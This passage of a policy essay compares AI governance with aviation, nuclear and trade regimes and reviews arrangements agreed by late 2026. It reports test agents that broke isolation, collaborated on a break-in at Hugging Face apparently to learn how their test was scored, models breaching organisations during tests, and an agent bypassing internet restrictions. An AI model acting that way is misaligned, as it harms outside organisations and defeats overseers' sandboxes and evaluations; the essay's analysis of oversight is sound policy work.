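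Large institutions take a long time to build. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The later talks also covered harder subjects, so the number of parties does not fully explain the delay. Cihon and colleagues expect AI negotiations to be especially slow because a few states have far more at stake than the rest and companies know more about AI than governments do.

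A central body may also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement weakened its legal obligations so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central institution could be worse than scattered ones, because it would be hard to replace. They advised watching whether the existing bodies learned to work together. This was reasonable in 2020, but waiting is riskier now that AI is advancing so quickly.

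The existing bodies have not merged since then. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, and its report describes a Chinese proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The United States had promoted a network of national AI safety institutes that test models together. American resistance to broader bodies goes back to at least 2019, when the United States blocked a Canadian and French proposal for an international AI panel at the G7, a group of large democracies. The talks then moved to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

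Wasil and colleagues looked at five security agreements, none of them among the three precedents. Besides verification, they stress giving powerful states a larger say. The IAEA, for example, reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology. Their cases also show how an unrelated dispute can damage an agreement. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the nuclear arms treaty New START, citing Western support for Ukraine. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate their controls on sensitive exports, updates to the control lists need every member's consent, and other members have accused Russia of blocking them. Countries that jointly controlled AI chips would face the same danger if they required unanimity.

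Most authors in Hatz's review of nuclear comparisons reject copying the IAEA directly for AI. Many would combine functions from several institutions, such as scientific assessment from one and safety standards from another. The authors most optimistic about precedents write about national safety regulation. Their optimism is reasonable, because a national regulator can already fine a company or close a plant, while most international bodies must ask a government to do it.

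### Who investigated the attack on Hugging Face?

In an attack lasting from 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own test, whereas an airline knows at once when it has lost an aircraft.

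OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated and published reports on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

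| | Airline accident under ICAO's rules | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Lead investigator | Authority of the country where it happened | OpenAI, with separate reports by METR and Redwood |
| Access to evidence | Legal powers over wreckage and records | Outside groups needed OpenAI's cooperation |
| First detailed report | Due within 30 days | 44 days after the attack ended |
| Power to halt operations | National regulators can ground aircraft | OpenAI paused some of its own training |

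In some respects the investigation compares well with those in aviation. The outside groups published quickly, while many aviation investigators never finish a final report. The groups also looked for the cause of the agents' behaviour instead of someone to punish, and described it in enough detail for other developers to learn from.

The main weakness is that the company under investigation controlled the evidence. METR and Redwood are private organisations and cannot compel a company to hand over records. If OpenAI had refused to cooperate, they would have had little to publish. American officials can compel disclosure, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). But a congressional inquiry is partly meant to establish who is responsible, and Annex 13 is meant to keep that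 task separate from the safety investigation.

It is also unclear which country would lead under an aviation-style rule. Unlike a crash, an online attack can start in one country, pass through computers in several others and do its damage somewhere else. Governments would have to settle this in advance, perhaps by having the developer's home country lead and guaranteeing the victim's country a role.

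Developers also had no common system for warning one another. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, in incidents going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). If Anthropic had noticed earlier and reported the first case confidentially, as pilots report near misses, OpenAI might have checked its own tests sooner. Hatz cites a proposal by Ortega that developers should decide beforehand which events they must report. Otherwise each company judges its own incidents after they happen, when it has most to lose from disclosing them.

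OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September, an agent in another training run got around a restriction on internet access, and OpenAI announced a broader pause, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI made both decisions itself, and no outside authority had to approve the restart, whereas the FAA had to approve the 737 MAX's return to service.

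### What states and companies had agreed by December 2026

| Arrangement | Legal force | Element of the older regimes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Binds companies that supply the EU | Safety conditions for entering a large market | Standards agreed with other countries |
| White House accord | None | Outside audits | Penalties, and any role for other governments |
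| Embedded evaluators | None | Inspection by outsiders | Legal power to stop a project |
| US–China dialogue | None | Warnings about incidents | Limits on either side, and checks on them |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | None over developers | Shared scientific assessment | Controls that new findings could tighten |

The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and order a company to withdraw one from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can therefore make access to European customers depend on meeting its rules, much as it does with its list of banned airlines.

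However, the EU assesses each company, while the FAA rates the government that oversees an airline. A country that regulates its AI developers well does not win them easier access to the EU market, so the EU's rules give other governments little reason to improve their regulation. The rules also do not apply to purely military systems.

In the United States the main agreement is voluntary. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". In October he chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The accord resembles the airline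 industry's own safety audit more than ICAO's audits of governments. But an airline that fails the industry's audit can lose its membership and its codeshare partners, while the accord has no legal penalty for a company that ignores its auditor.

Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would let outside experts work inside the company as evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators would see a company's work more closely than an auditor who visits occasionally. At Boeing, by contrast, the company's own employees did the regulator's work. The evaluators' independence will depend on who pays them, whether they can publish unfavorable findings without permission and whether anyone with legal authority must consider those findings. The promises are also voluntary, so either company can withdraw them.

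After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House promised a meeting by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or "SI", instead of "AI".

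On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could be useful even without a treaty. But Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, as described by Hatz, found that sharing complicated safety technology takes a great deal of trust because each side risks revealing secrets. A test for dangerous abilities may likewise reveal what a country's own models can do.

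Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese state news agency reported more vaguely that Xi had called for AI to stay under human control. Even on Bessent's account, this was an understanding between two leaders with no announced means of checking it. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported the same day that the details of the incident channel were still to come.

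At the summit, Trump also rejected global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His government had taken the same position at the UN, where Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on 23 September. The Council is one of the few UN bodies that can bind every member state, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions.

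The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes fresh friction between the United States and China over American restrictions on advanced chips, which Bessent said would continue. The Montreal Protocol offered to lift trade restrictions on non-parties that met its limits. The United States has made China no such offer, so the chip restrictions, its strongest means of pressure, give China no reason to accept safety rules.
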